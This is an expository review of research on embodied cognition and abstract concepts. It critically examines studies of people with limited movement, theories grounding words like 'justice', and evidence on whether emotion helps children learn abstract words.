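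Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that children who cannot fetch a toy have more reason to tell someone else where it is. They would then use language to get what other children get by moving, and practise spatial words more often. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière also suggest that children with SMA pay closer attention to their surroundings, based partly on a task in which 14 children with type 2 were better than healthy children at finding a hidden object. However, *The C-not-B error* reports that the healthy children improved dramatically when the researchers changed the time between hiding the toy and the child's response. The healthy children may have done worse the first time because they searched too impulsively, not because they knew less about where things were.

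### Adults born without arms

Adults born without arms have had decades to learn about hand actions without performing any. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born with missing or severely shortened arms in eight experiments. Despite some variation between individuals, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm and hand actions as well as people with typical arms did.

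This is strong evidence that people can understand an action without re-enacting it in the part of the motor system that would normally perform it. Most of these experiments were about actions that people watched, so they are only indirect evidence about words. Still, someone who can watch a movement and tell what the person is doing and what will happen next already has most of the knowledge that "grasp" or "throw" expresses.

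Kadieva and colleagues note that children born with a missing limb do not show cognitive difficulties like those of their own patients with brachial plexus palsy, and they attribute this to the early use of artificial limbs. The children in the study they cite had one affected arm, and children with brachial plexus palsy usually have a healthy arm too, so being unable to use one hand is unlikely to explain the patients' difficulties by itself. Artificial limbs may explain the difference, but so may the difficult birth that injured the patients' nerves, since such a birth can also harm the brain.

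A defender of the constitution claim can point out that many people born without arms pick things up with their feet and may simulate other people's grasps as foot movements. If so, understanding "grasp" does not require the hand area of the motor cortex. People who have never grasped with their hands or feet would have to simulate something else, such as the sight of a hand closing on a cup.

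## What makes a concept abstract, and what could ground it?

Someone who has never grasped anything can still watch another person grasp a cup. Justice cannot be observed in the same way, because a fair verdict, an equal share of a cake and a deserved punishment look nothing alike, and none of them is justice itself. Anyone who thinks word meanings rest on the body has to explain what the body could contribute to a concept with such varied instances.

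Psychologists usually call a concept abstract if it has no single, bounded referent that people can perceive. *Abstract concepts*, a review of methods and influences, adds that the instances of an abstract concept tend to have few elements in common, so people and cultures can understand the same word quite differently. Neither feature divides words cleanly into two groups. Borghi, Binkofski and colleagues (2017), in *The challenge of abstract concepts*, give the example of a euro, whose colour and weight people can perceive but whose exchange value they cannot.

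### Degrees and kinds of abstractness

In *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018) asked German speakers to rate nouns from 1 (abstract) to 6 (concrete). The 296 abstract nouns averaged 2.55, and a smaller set of concrete nouns averaged 5.72. But the two sets overlapped, since the abstract nouns ranged from "fantasy" (1.33) to "thirst" (4.27) and the lowest-rated concrete noun scored 3.80.

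Abstractness is therefore a matter of degree, but words are not spread evenly along the scale. In *The representation of abstract words*, Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues (2011) examined ratings of more than 4,000 English words and found two separate peaks, one for abstract words and one for concrete words. The *Consensus Paper*'s claim that researchers have clearly overcome the old distinction between the two seems to go too far, because most words fall near one end of the scale or the other.

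Harpaintner and colleagues asked 60 other volunteers to write down the properties, situations or associations that abstract nouns brought to mind. Each volunteer received 50 nouns, and ten people responded to each noun. Two coders then sorted the answers by type. For "sympathy", they would count "hug" as a movement, "friends" as social, "joy" as an inner state and "sun" as a mere verbal association.

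On average, 34% of the answers described something people can perceive or do, 33% an inner state or emotion, 26% a verbal association and 8% a social situation. These shares varied widely between nouns. The perceptual and motor share, for example, ranged from 0% for some nouns to 92% for one. The researchers divided most of the nouns into three groups. The largest, with 131 nouns such as "fitness" and "observation", had many perceptual and motor properties. Another 113, such as "nightmare" and "criticism", had many inner and social ones. Verbal associations dominated for only 42, such as "theory" and "dignity".

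Perception and action came first, if only by a small margin, which is striking because the researchers had chosen the words for their lack of a perceivable referent. But they had also left out scientific, religious and rarely used words, which people probably learn mostly through language, and had told the volunteers to avoid synonyms. Both choices would tend to lower the share of verbal associations. Harpaintner and colleagues also acknowledge that a person who writes "hug" has not necessarily mentally re-enacted one.

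Villani (2022), in *Variety, Flexibility, and Use of Abstract Concepts*, used ratings instead of lists. In this study, 304 Italian speakers rated 425 abstract nouns on 15 dimensions, including how much a word involves the senses, emotion, the mouth or the hand, and how much people need others to help them understand it. The nouns fell into four groups:

- 73 physical, spatial, temporal and quantitative words, such as "number", "litre" and "acceleration"
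- 81 words about the self and social life, such as "politeness", "wedding" and "conflict"
- 125 philosophical and spiritual words, such as "ethics", "faith" and "logic"
- 146 words for emotions and inner states, such as "anger", "mourning" and "revenge"

The number of groups is fairly uncertain. Only 8 of the 26 statistical criteria that Villani consulted favoured four groups, and only 7 of 26 favoured Harpaintner's three. Some words also seem oddly placed, such as "freedom" and "responsibility" in the emotional group and "value" and "principle" in the philosophical one. *Quantifying the Multidimensionality of Abstract Concepts*, a later set of Italian norms, suggests why, as words such as "honour" and "belief" score high on several dimensions at once. Different researchers have classed "honour" as social or as emotional.

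Comparing "justice", "number" and "grief" with "table" makes these differences clearer. Most people would probably describe a table by its legs and top, the room it stands in and what they do at it. Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings (2004), in *Situating Abstract Concepts*, found roughly this pattern for "sofa", "car" and "bird", whereas people described "truth", "freedom" and "invention" in terms of communication, institutions and beliefs. "Number" fits neither pattern well. Villani's raters associated the group of words it belongs to with physical interaction and only weakly with inner experience, and according to *A Future of Words*, low numbers also engage the hand, because people count on their fingers. "Mourning", which is close to "grief", belongs to a group that scored high for inner experience. For "justice", Harpaintner and colleagues imagine a court hearing that leaves one side triumphant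 and the other shocked, while Borghi and colleagues mention a less emotional property, "bureaucratic".

The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested a simpler scene that could ground "justice", in which one person gets two cookies and another gets three. Suppose the person with two is a child who protests, and a parent tells the child that justice requires equal shares. In each of the following theories, the word's meaning comes from something different in this scene.

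### Metaphors from the body

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that people understand abstract things by mapping them onto more familiar physical ones. For example, people often picture justice as a scale. Reinboth and Farkaš (2022), in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, explain how this mapping could start with the child's own body. A toddler who leans too far has to correct the lean to stay upright. The brain circuits involved in balancing would later become linked to situations where one side has too much and the other too little. A child with two cookies would then understand unequal shares as an imbalance that another cookie could correct.

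Some of the best evidence concerns time. Daniel Casasanto and Lera Boroditsky showed people lines growing across a screen and asked them to reproduce either a line's length or the time it took to grow. A line's length affected people's estimates of its duration, but its duration did not affect their estimates of its length. We would expect this asymmetry if people think about time partly in terms of space. The effect is more than a habit of speech, since the task involved no sentences about time.

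Other experiments by Casasanto concern good and bad, which are closer to "justice". Right-handers tend to associate good things with the right and left-handers with the left, even though idioms such as "my right-hand man" favour the right. The association reversed in people whose dominant hand had become the clumsier one after a stroke, and in healthy people after a few minutes with an artificial handicap. Casasanto and colleagues conclude that left-handers and right-handers have different concepts of good and bad. Bodily experience clearly affects these judgements, but a person whose preferred side changes in a few minutes has presumably not changed their mind about what "good" means. People may associate a side with goodness without that side being part of the concept.

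The main difficulty is that a metaphor leaves out too much. A child cannot learn from a scale whether a hungrier brother should get more, or whether effort counts. To know which features of balance apply to justice, the child seems to need some idea of justice already. Timing is also a problem. Borghi and colleagues report that children understand metaphors poorly until they are eight to ten, although about 10% of the words they use at around two are abstract. In Lakoff's view, the link can form before a child can interpret figures of speech, provided that the two experiences occur together. This is plausible for time and distance, since longer journeys usually take longer, but it is less clear when a toddler would experience physical imbalance and unfair treatment together.

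### Re-enacting whole situations

Barsalou's theory of simulation, explained earlier for "cup", can be extended from objects to situations. According to Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings, concrete and abstract concepts both include information about people, objects, settings, events and mental states, but they differ in focus. "Cookie" picks out an object in a situation, while "justice" picks out a relation between what a child expected and what the child got. Memories of an unfair turn on a swing or an undeserved punishment would add to the concept. When the child later heard "justice", the child would re-enact parts of such episodes, including the mental states.

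Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings tested the idea by asking people to list properties of nine concepts: three concrete, three abstract and three in between, such as "farming". People described background situations for all nine, and the similarities between the three types were more striking than the differences. The researchers called the study exploratory, and nine concepts are too few to represent a vocabulary.

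A brain-imaging study by Christine Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues (2013) provides better evidence. Participants thought about an abstract word such as "convince" and then judged whether it applied to a picture, for example one of a politician speaking. "Convince" activated areas that people use to think about other minds, and "arithmetic" activated areas for dealing with numbers, so the activity depended on what each word is about. But matching words to pictures encourages people to imagine scenes, which they may not do in ordinary conversation.

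The theory also seems to suit some abstract words better than others. Borghi and colleagues describe an experiment in which reading a short scenario helped people recognise words for relations between people, such as "ignore", but not words for mental states, such as "depressed". The theory's largest gap concerns mental states. It is fairly clear what the brain could reactivate from seeing a cup, but much less clear what it records when a child feels they deserve another cookie. Barsalou and Wiemer-Hastings say only that a simulation could represent such content in principle.

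### Feelings as the missing experience

Kousta and colleagues propose that all concepts combine sensory, motor, emotional and linguistic information, but that concrete concepts depend more on the senses and movement, and abstract ones more on emotion. A child's anger at getting fewer cookies would then contribute to the concept "justice", just as handling a cup contributes to the concept "cup". Vigliocco and colleagues later suggested that emotion helps children start learning abstract words, an idea the next section examines.

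The evidence comes mainly from how fast adults decide whether a string of letters is a real word, which they usually do faster for concrete words. Kousta and colleagues had 58 English speakers judge abstract and concrete words matched on familiarity, length, how easily people can picture the meaning and several other features. The participants responded faster to the abstract words, averaging 568 milliseconds compared with 590 for the concrete ones. In a further experiment with 774 emotionally neutral words, concreteness made no reliable difference once the researchers adjusted for other features. The researchers concluded that people had responded faster to abstract words in the first experiment because those words tend to carry more emotion.

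These results are hard to generalise because abstract words matched to concrete ones for ease of picturing are not typical abstract words. Kousta and colleagues also analysed a larger set of 2,330 words and found that people responded faster to the concrete words, but not after the analysis adjusted for ease of picturing and other features. A reader can also recognise a word quickly because it is exciting or upsetting, even if that feeling is not part of the word's meaning.

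Brain imaging has not settled whether emotion grounds abstract concepts. Vigliocco's group found that an area involved in regulating emotion responded to abstract words but not to concrete ones. When Laura Skipper and colleagues controlled for how emotional the words were, abstract words no longer produced more activity there. Winter's *Abstract concepts and emotion* (2022) uses evidence from different languages to argue against emotional grounding.

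Even if emotion matters, it cannot distinguish abstract words from concrete ones, or one abstract word from another. *From Affordances to Abstract Words* describes rating studies in which "trust" ended up near "chocolate" because both have strong emotional content. The child's anger about the cookies could equally well go with "theft" or "revenge", so something other than emotion has to explain why "justice", unlike "revenge", requires equal shares.

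### Learning from what other people say

In Borghi and colleagues' own theory, Words As social Tools, that further ingredient is the social use of language. Unequal cookies, a missed turn and a court verdict have so little in common that a child is unlikely to group them without help. The child learns from the shared word that they belong together, and from other people's explanations why they do. Even after learning the word, an adult thinking about "justice" may still rely on language, by talking silently to themselves or preparing to ask someone who knows more. The theory therefore predicts that abstract words engage the brain's system for moving the mouth, while many concrete words engage the system for moving the hand.

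Borghi and colleagues tested this in 2011 by teaching adults made-up categories. The concrete categories were objects that participants could move around a computer screen. The abstract ones were groups of objects that moved and interacted, which participants could only watch. Participants then answered questions about the categories by pressing a key or saying "yes" into a microphone. Pressing a key favoured the concrete categories, while speaking favoured the abstract ones. The advantage of speaking was larger when the researchers had explained what an abstract category meant as well as naming it.

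Because the categories were new, differences in word frequency cannot explain the result. But participants had handled the concrete objects and not the abstract ones, so the hand's advantage may reflect that training. The increase after verbal explanations is more informative because it links the mouth to how people learned the category. It does not show that the mouth contributes to understanding, since the activity could be a by-product, as with "kick" and the leg area.

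Villani's ratings fit the social part of the theory. Words that some raters judged more abstract tended to be ones for which other raters felt a greater need for help from other people (a correlation of 0.5). However, these ratings of need record only what adults believe about learning. Borghi and colleagues themselves describe as speculative the link between how people learn a word and how they later represent it.

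### Language alongside simulation

Other theories also combine language with bodily experience but give conversation a smaller role. The psychologist Allan Paivio proposed that people store concrete words both verbally and as images, and abstract words mainly verbally. "Religion" would bring an image to mind only through a concrete word such as "church". Paivio's theory explains why people find concrete words easier to remember, and it fits the finding that brain damage sometimes affects one kind of word much more than the other.

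Barsalou and colleagues later proposed the language and situated simulation theory, which applies to every word. Someone who hears "justice" first thinks of associated words, perhaps "law" and "court", and slightly later simulates a situation. The associations alone may be enough for an easy task. In a brain-imaging study by Kyle Simmons and colleagues, people silently listed properties of concepts. Early in the task, this activated areas that were also active when people produced word associations. Later in the task, it activated areas that were also active when they imagined situations.

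The philosopher Guy Dove gives language a larger role. He argues that people first learn words through their senses and movements, but that language then becomes a new system of thought in which words get meaning from their relations to other words. The cookies might give a child a start on "justice", while most of what a lawyer knows about it would come from its connections with "right", "evidence" and "appeal". This account explains well how people can reason about things they could never perceive directly.

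In Harpaintner's lists, verbal associations made up only about a quarter of the answers and were no more common for the more abstract nouns than for the less abstract ones. These results fit Paivio's theory poorly. They are consistent with Barsalou's theory, because Barsalou does not claim that abstract words depend more on language than concrete ones do. For the same reason, his theory explains little about what makes a word abstract. Dove's theory addresses that question, but Borghi and colleagues object that it does not cover how people acquire concepts and is unclear about which parts of language are amodal. They also see no reason why a language system that people learn by hearing and speaking should have to become amodal.

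### Direct and indirect pathways

Reinboth and Farkaš try to combine these ideas in a graded account. In their account, every concept gets its meaning both directly, through perception, action, interoception and emotion, and indirectly, through language and social interaction. The more abstract a concept is, the more it depends on the indirect pathway. The child's anger and the sight of the cookies would ground "justice" directly, and the parent's explanation would ground it indirectly.

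The account is called "ultimate" grounding because the indirect pathway depends on the direct one, much as in Harnad's dictionary argument. Even "infinity", which cannot have a physical referent, would be grounded this way.

Reinboth and Farkaš use research on the Buddhist idea of dissatisfaction to illustrate what the direct pathway adds. People who knew the idea only from teaching had a rather vague notion of it, but after repeated experience in practice, they reported that it had acquired a new meaning. Reinboth and Farkaš describe this understanding as coming "from inside", and allow that people can understand a concept such as justice without it.

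That concession affects the three claims about the body. If a person can understand "justice" through language and social interaction alone, then direct experience of injustice may deepen the concept but is not necessary for it. It also does not follow, just as it did not for "cup", that re-enacting bodily experience is part of understanding the word. The graded account is more convincing as a theory of where meanings come from than as a theory of what happens in the mind of someone reading a legal judgment.

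### What should we expect of children?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from adults, who have used abstract words for years. Studies of children could distinguish between the theories better, because the theories differ on which abstract words should be easiest to learn and what should help children learn them. The emotional theory's prediction is explicit. The other predictions in the table are inferred from the proposed mechanisms, for words that children hear equally often.

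| Theory | Which abstract words should come first? | What should speed learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual metaphor | Words with a familiar physical counterpart, such as "similar" (close together) | Experience of the physical counterpart |
| Situated simulation | Words for events that recur in the child's life, such as "promise" | Taking part in such events while hearing the word |
| Emotional grounding | Pleasant or unpleasant words, before neutral ones such as "theme" | Feeling and recognising emotions |
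| Words as social tools | Words that people around the child often explain | Conversation, explanations and chances to ask |
| Language plus simulation | Words that occur with many words the child already knows | Hearing the word in informative sentences |

Some of these predictions are hard to separate. A quarrel over cookies is a recurring situation, arouses strong feelings and usually leads a parent to explain something. If children learn "fair" early, that would fit every theory except perhaps the first. Researchers would need words for which the theories' predictions differ, such as an emotional word that parents rarely explain and a neutral one that they explain often.

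The last two rows differ mainly in whether another person has to be involved. If children learned as much from a recording as from a parent who used the same sentences and answered their questions, that would count against the social theory. Borghi and colleagues similarly ask whether people could acquire abstract words from written texts. The graded account is harder to include in the table because nearly every other theory also implies that children should generally learn words earlier the more concrete they are.

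### Can so broad a theory be refuted?

Early embodied theories made the risky claim that understanding a word involves the systems for perceiving and moving. The list of relevant systems has since grown. *What's on the Inside Counts* argues that "sensorimotor" should include emotion and other sensations from inside the body. Borghi and colleagues add speech and social interaction. They describe their theory as fully embodied but also call it a weak form of embodiment.

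Each addition is reasonable, since fear and hunger are bodily states and people speak with their mouths. But if all of these count, it is hard to imagine a child learning any word without bodily experience. Almost any set of answers in Harpaintner's study would have fit some grounded theory. The group of nouns with many perceptual properties supports grounding in the senses, the group with many inner and social properties supports grounding in emotion and social life, and the researchers consider even the group with many verbal associations compatible with theories that count language as grounded. The results do count against the view that abstract words rest on a verbal code alone, but few researchers now defend that view.

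If abstract words have emotion and sensations from inside the body (interoception) in common, more abstract words should score higher for interoception. An earlier study had found such a link, but Villani found none among abstract nouns. Words such as "pain" and "cold" scored high for interoception but low for abstractness, while the reverse was true of "republic". This is evidence that interoception isn't a general basis for abstract words, although it may still matter for some.

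Another way to test the theory is to predict which kind of experience matters for which kind of word, and then interfere with that experience. In another of Villani's studies, people rated how difficult words were while squeezing a ball, chewing gum, estimating their own heartbeats or repeatedly articulating sounds. Estimating heartbeats made emotional, philosophical and spiritual words seem harder. Squeezing a ball interfered mostly with words for tools and, among the abstract words, with physical and quantitative ones.

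The result for philosophical words is less reassuring, since there was little reason to expect heartbeats to affect a word like "logic". The study also measured how difficult words seemed, and a word can seem harder even when the reader understands it just as well. To test whether feeling is part of what "grief" means, researchers could study people who have difficulty sensing their own bodies. If these people could tell grief from regret and disappointment as well as anyone else, and could say what each would lead a person to do, it would be hard to argue that understanding the word requires re-enacting the bodily feeling.

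## When do children learn abstract words, and does emotion help?

If emotion helps children learn abstract words, they should learn pleasant and unpleasant ones before neutral ones. Most studies have tested this in schoolchildren, but children start using abstract words years earlier, and their first ones are very different from "justice".

### First signs in infancy

Bergelson and Swingley (2013), in *The acquisition of abstract words by young infants*, showed 98 infants aged 6 to 16 months pairs of videos side by side. In one pair, someone peered into an empty bowl in one video and waved at the camera in the other. The infant's parent then said "all gone" or "hi". On average, infants looked at the matching video from about 10 months, and did so much more reliably from about 14 months.

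Children learn words for things earlier than abstract words. Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, confirmed that infants understand some common words at 6 to 9 months. Abstract words may come later because they are harder to match with what is happening. In recordings of mothers with their infants, mothers often named an object while it was present but were less likely to say a word such as "eat" during the matching event.

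The study may not show that infants understood "all gone". Infants may prefer one video whatever they hear, so the researchers measured whether hearing a word shifted that preference. An infant who knew only one of the two words could still show a shift. According to *Bergelson & Swingley (2013)*, a blog post about the study, the infants may well have known "hi" but not "all gone".

In *Moving Beyond "Nouns in the Lab"*, Casey, Potter and colleagues add that the 10- to 13-month-olds succeeded mainly on one pair of verbs, "kiss" and "dance". Both are easy to show in a video, so they are abstract only in the sense that they do not name objects.

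Casey and colleagues tested 33 infants aged 10 to 16 months on 12 words such as "uh-oh", "more" and "all gone". The infants saw two still pictures, such as a fallen cup and a person waving, and heard one of the words. They looked at the right picture 51% of the time, no better than chance, although parents reported that about 70% of the infants understood each word. The pandemic cut the study short, so the sample was smaller than planned. Still pictures may also be a poor test of such words. Parents say "uh-oh" when something falls, breaks or gets stuck, so no single scene matches it (Princeton Baby Lab, *What do babies think words like uh-oh, night-night, and hi mean?*).

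So nobody knows exactly when infants start to understand "all gone", but they say words like it early. "Uh-oh" is the fourth most common word that English-speaking children say at 16 months, after "mommy", "daddy" and "ball". Such words make up about a quarter of children's first 50 words.

Abstract words become more common during the second year. Bellagamba, Borghi and colleagues (*Abstractness emerges progressively over the second year of life*, 2022) filmed eight children playing with their mothers every two weeks from 12 to 24 months. They counted words that did not refer to the here and now, and found the largest increases at 12 to 15 months and at 22 to 24 months. These ages are rough because the study included only eight children.

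### The earliest abstract words

Reggin, Muraki and Pexman (2021), in *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge*, looked up the concreteness ratings of nearly 600 words on the CDI checklist. On the five-point scale, 96 words scored below 3, the usual cut-off for abstract words, and none was a noun. They included greetings and exclamations ("hi", "yes"), pronouns ("that", "they"), grammatical words ("the", "and", "with"), adverbs ("away", "why"), adjectives ("careful", "yucky") and verbs ("think", "like").

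Much of the research on what grounds abstract concepts used nouns, so it may not apply to these words. The ratings also make some of these words seem harder to learn than they are. Adults rate "bye" as abstract because they cannot point to it, but a child can learn it by waving at people who are leaving.

Reggin and colleagues found valence ratings (how pleasant or unpleasant a word's meaning is) for only 42 of the 96 words. Of these, 17 were positive, 18 neutral and 7 negative. Many of the other 54 are presumably grammatical words like "the", which express no obvious feeling. These counts give little support to the idea that emotion helps children start learning abstract words.

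A British checklist gives a somewhat better result. In *Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence* (2018), Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco found both kinds of rating for 345 of the checklist's words. Only 34 were abstract, and 68% of those were positive or negative, compared with 56% of the concrete words. But this comparison leaves out every word without a valence rating, and with so few abstract words the difference could easily be due to chance.

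### From one word in ten to four in ten

The usual timetable for later childhood comes from the same paper, in which Ponari and colleagues combined concreteness ratings for 13,266 English words with adults' estimates of when they had learned each one. Abstract words made up less than 10% of the words that children under four would know, and more than 40% by age 12. The share rose fastest at about age eight and a half.

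These figures are adults' estimates, and nobody tested children on the words. Adults are poor at judging when early words were learned and may assume that abstract words come late. Ponari and colleagues reply that the estimates agree well with how often words occur on a BBC television channel for children. That supports the general order, but how often a word is broadcast indicates whether children hear it, not whether they understand it.

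The figure for young children is probably too low because Ponari and colleagues used only words with valence ratings, which excludes many of the small grammatical words that toddlers say. Reggin and colleagues did not require valence ratings and found that about 16% of the words on the CDI are abstract.

The levelling off at about 40% may also be due to the word list. About 42% of the words on it are abstract, so if the percentages include every word learned up to a given age, they must end up near that figure. We can be fairly confident that the share of abstract words grows a great deal during the primary school years, but less confident about the exact percentages and the peak at eight and a half.

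Emotion words follow a similar course. Ponari and colleagues cite studies in which parents or teachers reported that the number of emotion words children knew rose sharply between the ages of about seven and ten. But having a feeling does not seem to be enough to learn its name. Even babies are sometimes calm, yet Reggin and colleagues describe research by Erik Nook and colleagues in which children understood "love" at four but "calm" only at ten.

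### Do children recognise emotional words better?

The adults estimated that both positive and negative abstract words were learned earlier than neutral ones. Among concrete words, they estimated that positive ones were learned early but negative ones slightly later than neutral ones. This is roughly what the emotional theory predicts, since only abstract words seem to benefit from both positive and negative emotion.

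Ponari and colleagues then tested children aged 6 to 11. The children heard real and made-up words and pressed a button to say which were real. The 48 real words included eight positive, eight negative and eight neutral abstract words. The researchers analysed the answers of 51 children in three age groups.

Emotion made a statistically significant difference only among the 8- and 9-year-olds, who recognised positive abstract words better than neutral ones (p = 0.03) but did no better with negative ones. The youngest children did badly overall, probably because half the words were too hard for them. The 10- and 11-year-olds had caught up on the neutral words. The advantage for positive words is weak evidence that emotion helps, because it was one modest difference among many comparisons and came from 16 children and eight words of each kind.

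Lund, Sidhu and Pexman (2019) used a similar task with children aged five, six and seven, but measured how fast they answered. Reggin and colleagues report that valence affected the answers of the six- and seven-year-olds but not the five-year-olds. Only the six-year-olds showed a stronger effect for abstract words, answering faster to positive abstract words than to neutral ones. The researchers had to use less abstract words than Ponari and colleagues had, because the words had to be ones such young children knew.

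In *Effects of Emotional Valence and Concreteness on Children's Recognition Memory*, Kim, Sidhu and Pexman (2020) gave 87 children aged seven and eight an unannounced memory test. The children first sorted 120 real words from made-up ones, then spent ten minutes on tasks such as handling small objects. Afterwards, they had to say which words in a new list they had heard before. They recognised 67% of the negative abstract words, compared with 61% of the neutral and 62% of the positive abstract words. Valence made no difference for concrete words.

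A child who answers "yes" to everything will recognise every old word, so researchers also take account of false alarms, which are new words that a child wrongly claims to have heard. They convert both rates to standard scores (*z*) and subtract one from the other:

*d′* = *z*(share of old words recognised) − *z*(share of new words wrongly recognised)

On this measure, the pattern that supported the emotional theory disappeared. Children remembered negative words better than positive ones, whether abstract or concrete, and remembered positive words worse than neutral ones. Kim and colleagues still conclude that emotion matters particularly for abstract words, but that conclusion depends on ignoring the false alarms. The children also probably knew most of the words already, so the experiment tested memory for words rather than word learning.

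### Teaching children new words

Experiments that teach new words are a more direct test. In *The role of emotional valence in learning novel abstract concepts*, Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco (2020) taught unfamiliar abstract words to children aged 7 to 10. Some words were positive, such as "insight", some were negative, such as "tyranny", and others were neutral, such as "trend". One group's lessons emphasised emotional information, and the other's emphasised facts.

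According to Reggin and colleagues, children up to the age of eight or nine learned the emotional words better. They gave better definitions of these words but were no more accurate at recognising them as real. The type of lesson made no difference.

The theory does not easily explain that last result. If children learn "tyranny" by connecting it with a feeling, a lesson that draws attention to the feeling should help. Ponari and colleagues conclude that the emotion has to belong to the word's own meaning. But "tyranny" may be easier than "trend" for another reason, perhaps because it is easier to tell a story about a tyrant.

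Invented words avoid this problem, because researchers can put the same word in a happy story for one child and a neutral story for another. Dong, Mak and colleagues did this with 118 children aged 7 to 11 in *How do children learn new words via reading emotional narratives?* (2025). The children read 15 invented adjectives, each in two very short stories. One story was about winning a "merous" prize, and another was about going to a "roific" library.

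Afterwards, the children recognised 75% of the words from negative stories and 73% of those from positive stories, but only 67% of those from neutral ones. The emotion must have come from the stories, since the words had no meaning of their own. But the children could have recognised the strings of letters without knowing what they meant.

The evidence that the children learned meanings is much weaker. When they saw a word alone and were asked whether it was positive, negative or neutral, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did far better when asked to suggest an English word with a similar meaning. Their suggestions averaged 3.27 on the nine-point valence scale for negative stories and 7.31 for positive ones. But the story was on the screen again during that task, so a child could choose a suitable word without having learned anything the first time.

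Dong and colleagues think Ponari and colleagues found no effect of the type of lesson because even their factual lessons contained many emotional words. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in that one used direct teaching over a week and the other used a single half-hour reading session.

*Emotional Words, Emotional Contexts*, a longer report of the same research by Dong, Mak and colleagues, raises a deeper problem for the emotional theory. The researchers analysed 103,541 stories written by children aged 7 to 13 and found a correlation of 0.46 between each word's valence and the average valence of the five content words on either side of it. A child who reads "tyranny" among words like "cruel" and "fear" could therefore work out that it means something bad without feeling afraid. If children learn emotional words more easily, this may be because the surrounding language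 gives them an extra clue, rather than because the words connect to a bodily state.

### At what age does emotion matter?

These studies disagree about the age at which emotion helps and which kind of emotion helps. Lund and colleagues found an advantage for positive abstract words at age six, but Ponari and colleagues found none before age eight. Kim and colleagues found that seven- and eight-year-olds remembered negative words best, while Dong and colleagues found benefits from both positive and negative stories in a group that included 11-year-olds.

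Some of the disagreement about age probably comes from the choice of words. An effect of emotion can show only when children know some of the words but not others. Lund and colleagues used easier words, so children would reach that stage at a younger age. Ponari and colleagues used harder words, and six-year-olds knew too few of them for an effect to show, while eleven-year-olds knew nearly all of them.

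The teaching experiment by Ponari and colleagues suggests that there may also be a real change with age, because the oldest children did not benefit from emotion even though the words were new to all the children. Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues have suggested that children rely on emotion until about nine and then increasingly on language, as they read more and meet more words in informative sentences. That would explain the result, but the evidence for a turning point at nine comes mostly from one research group. Dong and colleagues included older children, but too few to test whether the benefit of emotional stories shrinks with age.

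### What the interaction in a large vocabulary study means

Reggin and colleagues carried out the largest test. They used the grades from the American school tests described earlier rather than adults' memories. For the 9,916 words that had all the necessary ratings, they predicted the tested age using a regression, a formula that estimates one quantity from several others.

The emotional theory does not just predict that children learn emotional words earlier. It predicts that emotion helps more with abstract words than with concrete ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one property depends on the level of another. In a simplified form, the regression looks like this:

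tested age = constant + *a* × concreteness + *b* × emotion + *c* × (concreteness × emotion)

The number *c* measures the interaction. Suppose children know both neutral and emotional concrete words at grade 4, but know neutral abstract words at grade 8 and emotional abstract words at grade 7. Emotion then brings abstract words forward by one grade and concrete words by none, so *c* differs from zero. If emotion brought both kinds forward by one grade, *c* would be zero, because emotion would help with abstract words no more than with concrete ones.

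Valence runs from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant, so Reggin and colleagues included a squared term in their analysis, which lets both ends of the scale differ from the middle. They found the predicted interaction, in which children learned neutral abstract words later than neutral concrete words, but the gap was smaller for emotional words.

They found two similar interactions. Children learned abstract words later than concrete ones when both had low ratings for interoception, but not reliably later when both had high ratings. The same was true of ratings for action with the mouth. They found no such interaction for how exciting a word is or how much people associate it with movements of the rest of the head.

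The interactions are reliable but very small. Without them, the regression accounted for 42.6% of the variation in tested age, and adding them all raised this by about 0.75 percentage points. Frequency accounted for about 11% that no other measure explained, and concreteness for about 9%.

A share of variation can make an effect sound less important than it is, since emotion might matter a lot for a few words and not at all for most. But the coefficients are small too. They seem to be given per standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. If so, an abstract word with a high interoception rating comes only about a fifth of a school grade earlier than a similar word with an average rating. (This assumes that the first word is one standard deviation above average in interoception, and that both are one standard deviation more abstract than average.)

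### The mouth and the variety of contexts

Reggin and colleagues count the result for the mouth as support for embodiment, and it fits the theory that people learn and use abstract words through talking. But it hardly supports the emotional theory, because people use their mouths to talk about everything. Many of the abstract words with high ratings may describe kinds of talking, such as promising or thanking, which children hear and do every day. The interaction was also the weakest of the three (p = 0.031).

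The other evidence from children on this point is a study by Laura Barca and colleagues, which Reggin and colleagues describe. Eight- and nine-year-olds who had used a pacifier a lot when they were younger were particularly slow to respond to abstract words. Barca and colleagues infer that children need early talking to learn abstract words and that a pacifier interferes with it. But parents decide how long a child keeps a pacifier, and families that decide differently may also talk to their children differently.

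Reggin and colleagues also tested whether language matters more for abstract words, using a measure of how varied a word's contexts are. Children knew words with more varied contexts earlier, but this helped abstract and concrete words equally (the interaction was 0.00, p = 0.94). Of the two factors, only emotion had a special connection with abstract words, and it was small.

Language may still be important for abstract words. A word may appear in many contexts that reveal little about its meaning, and Reggin and colleagues did not measure how informative the sentences were. Variety of context also accounted for more of the variation on its own (1.2%) than all the interactions together, so it seems to help modestly with words in general.

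### Sensations inside the body

Pleasant and unpleasant feelings are only part of what people can sense in their own bodies. In *What's on the Inside Counts*, Serge Thill and Katherine Twomey proposed measuring a concept's "groundability", or how much of it a person can ground directly in experience, including emotions and other internal sensations.

In their account, a concept can combine what a person senses at one moment, what they sense over time, concepts they already have, and a name. "Yellow" needs little more than sight. "Lonely" has no particular look, but a child can feel lonely, so the word is more groundable than its low concreteness suggests. "Whatever" probably depends mostly on language. A child can acquire a concept only when its parts are available, so a concept built from several others should come later than one the child can feel directly.

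Thill and Twomey had no ratings of groundability, so they could not test this properly. They did examine the age at which children say words on the CDI, accounting for how often mothers say each word to children and how easily people can picture its meaning. Valence did not predict this age across 239 words (p = 0.74). Among the 151 words that also had ratings of how easily people can physically interact with the thing named, children said a word about 0.9 months earlier for each extra point on that scale.

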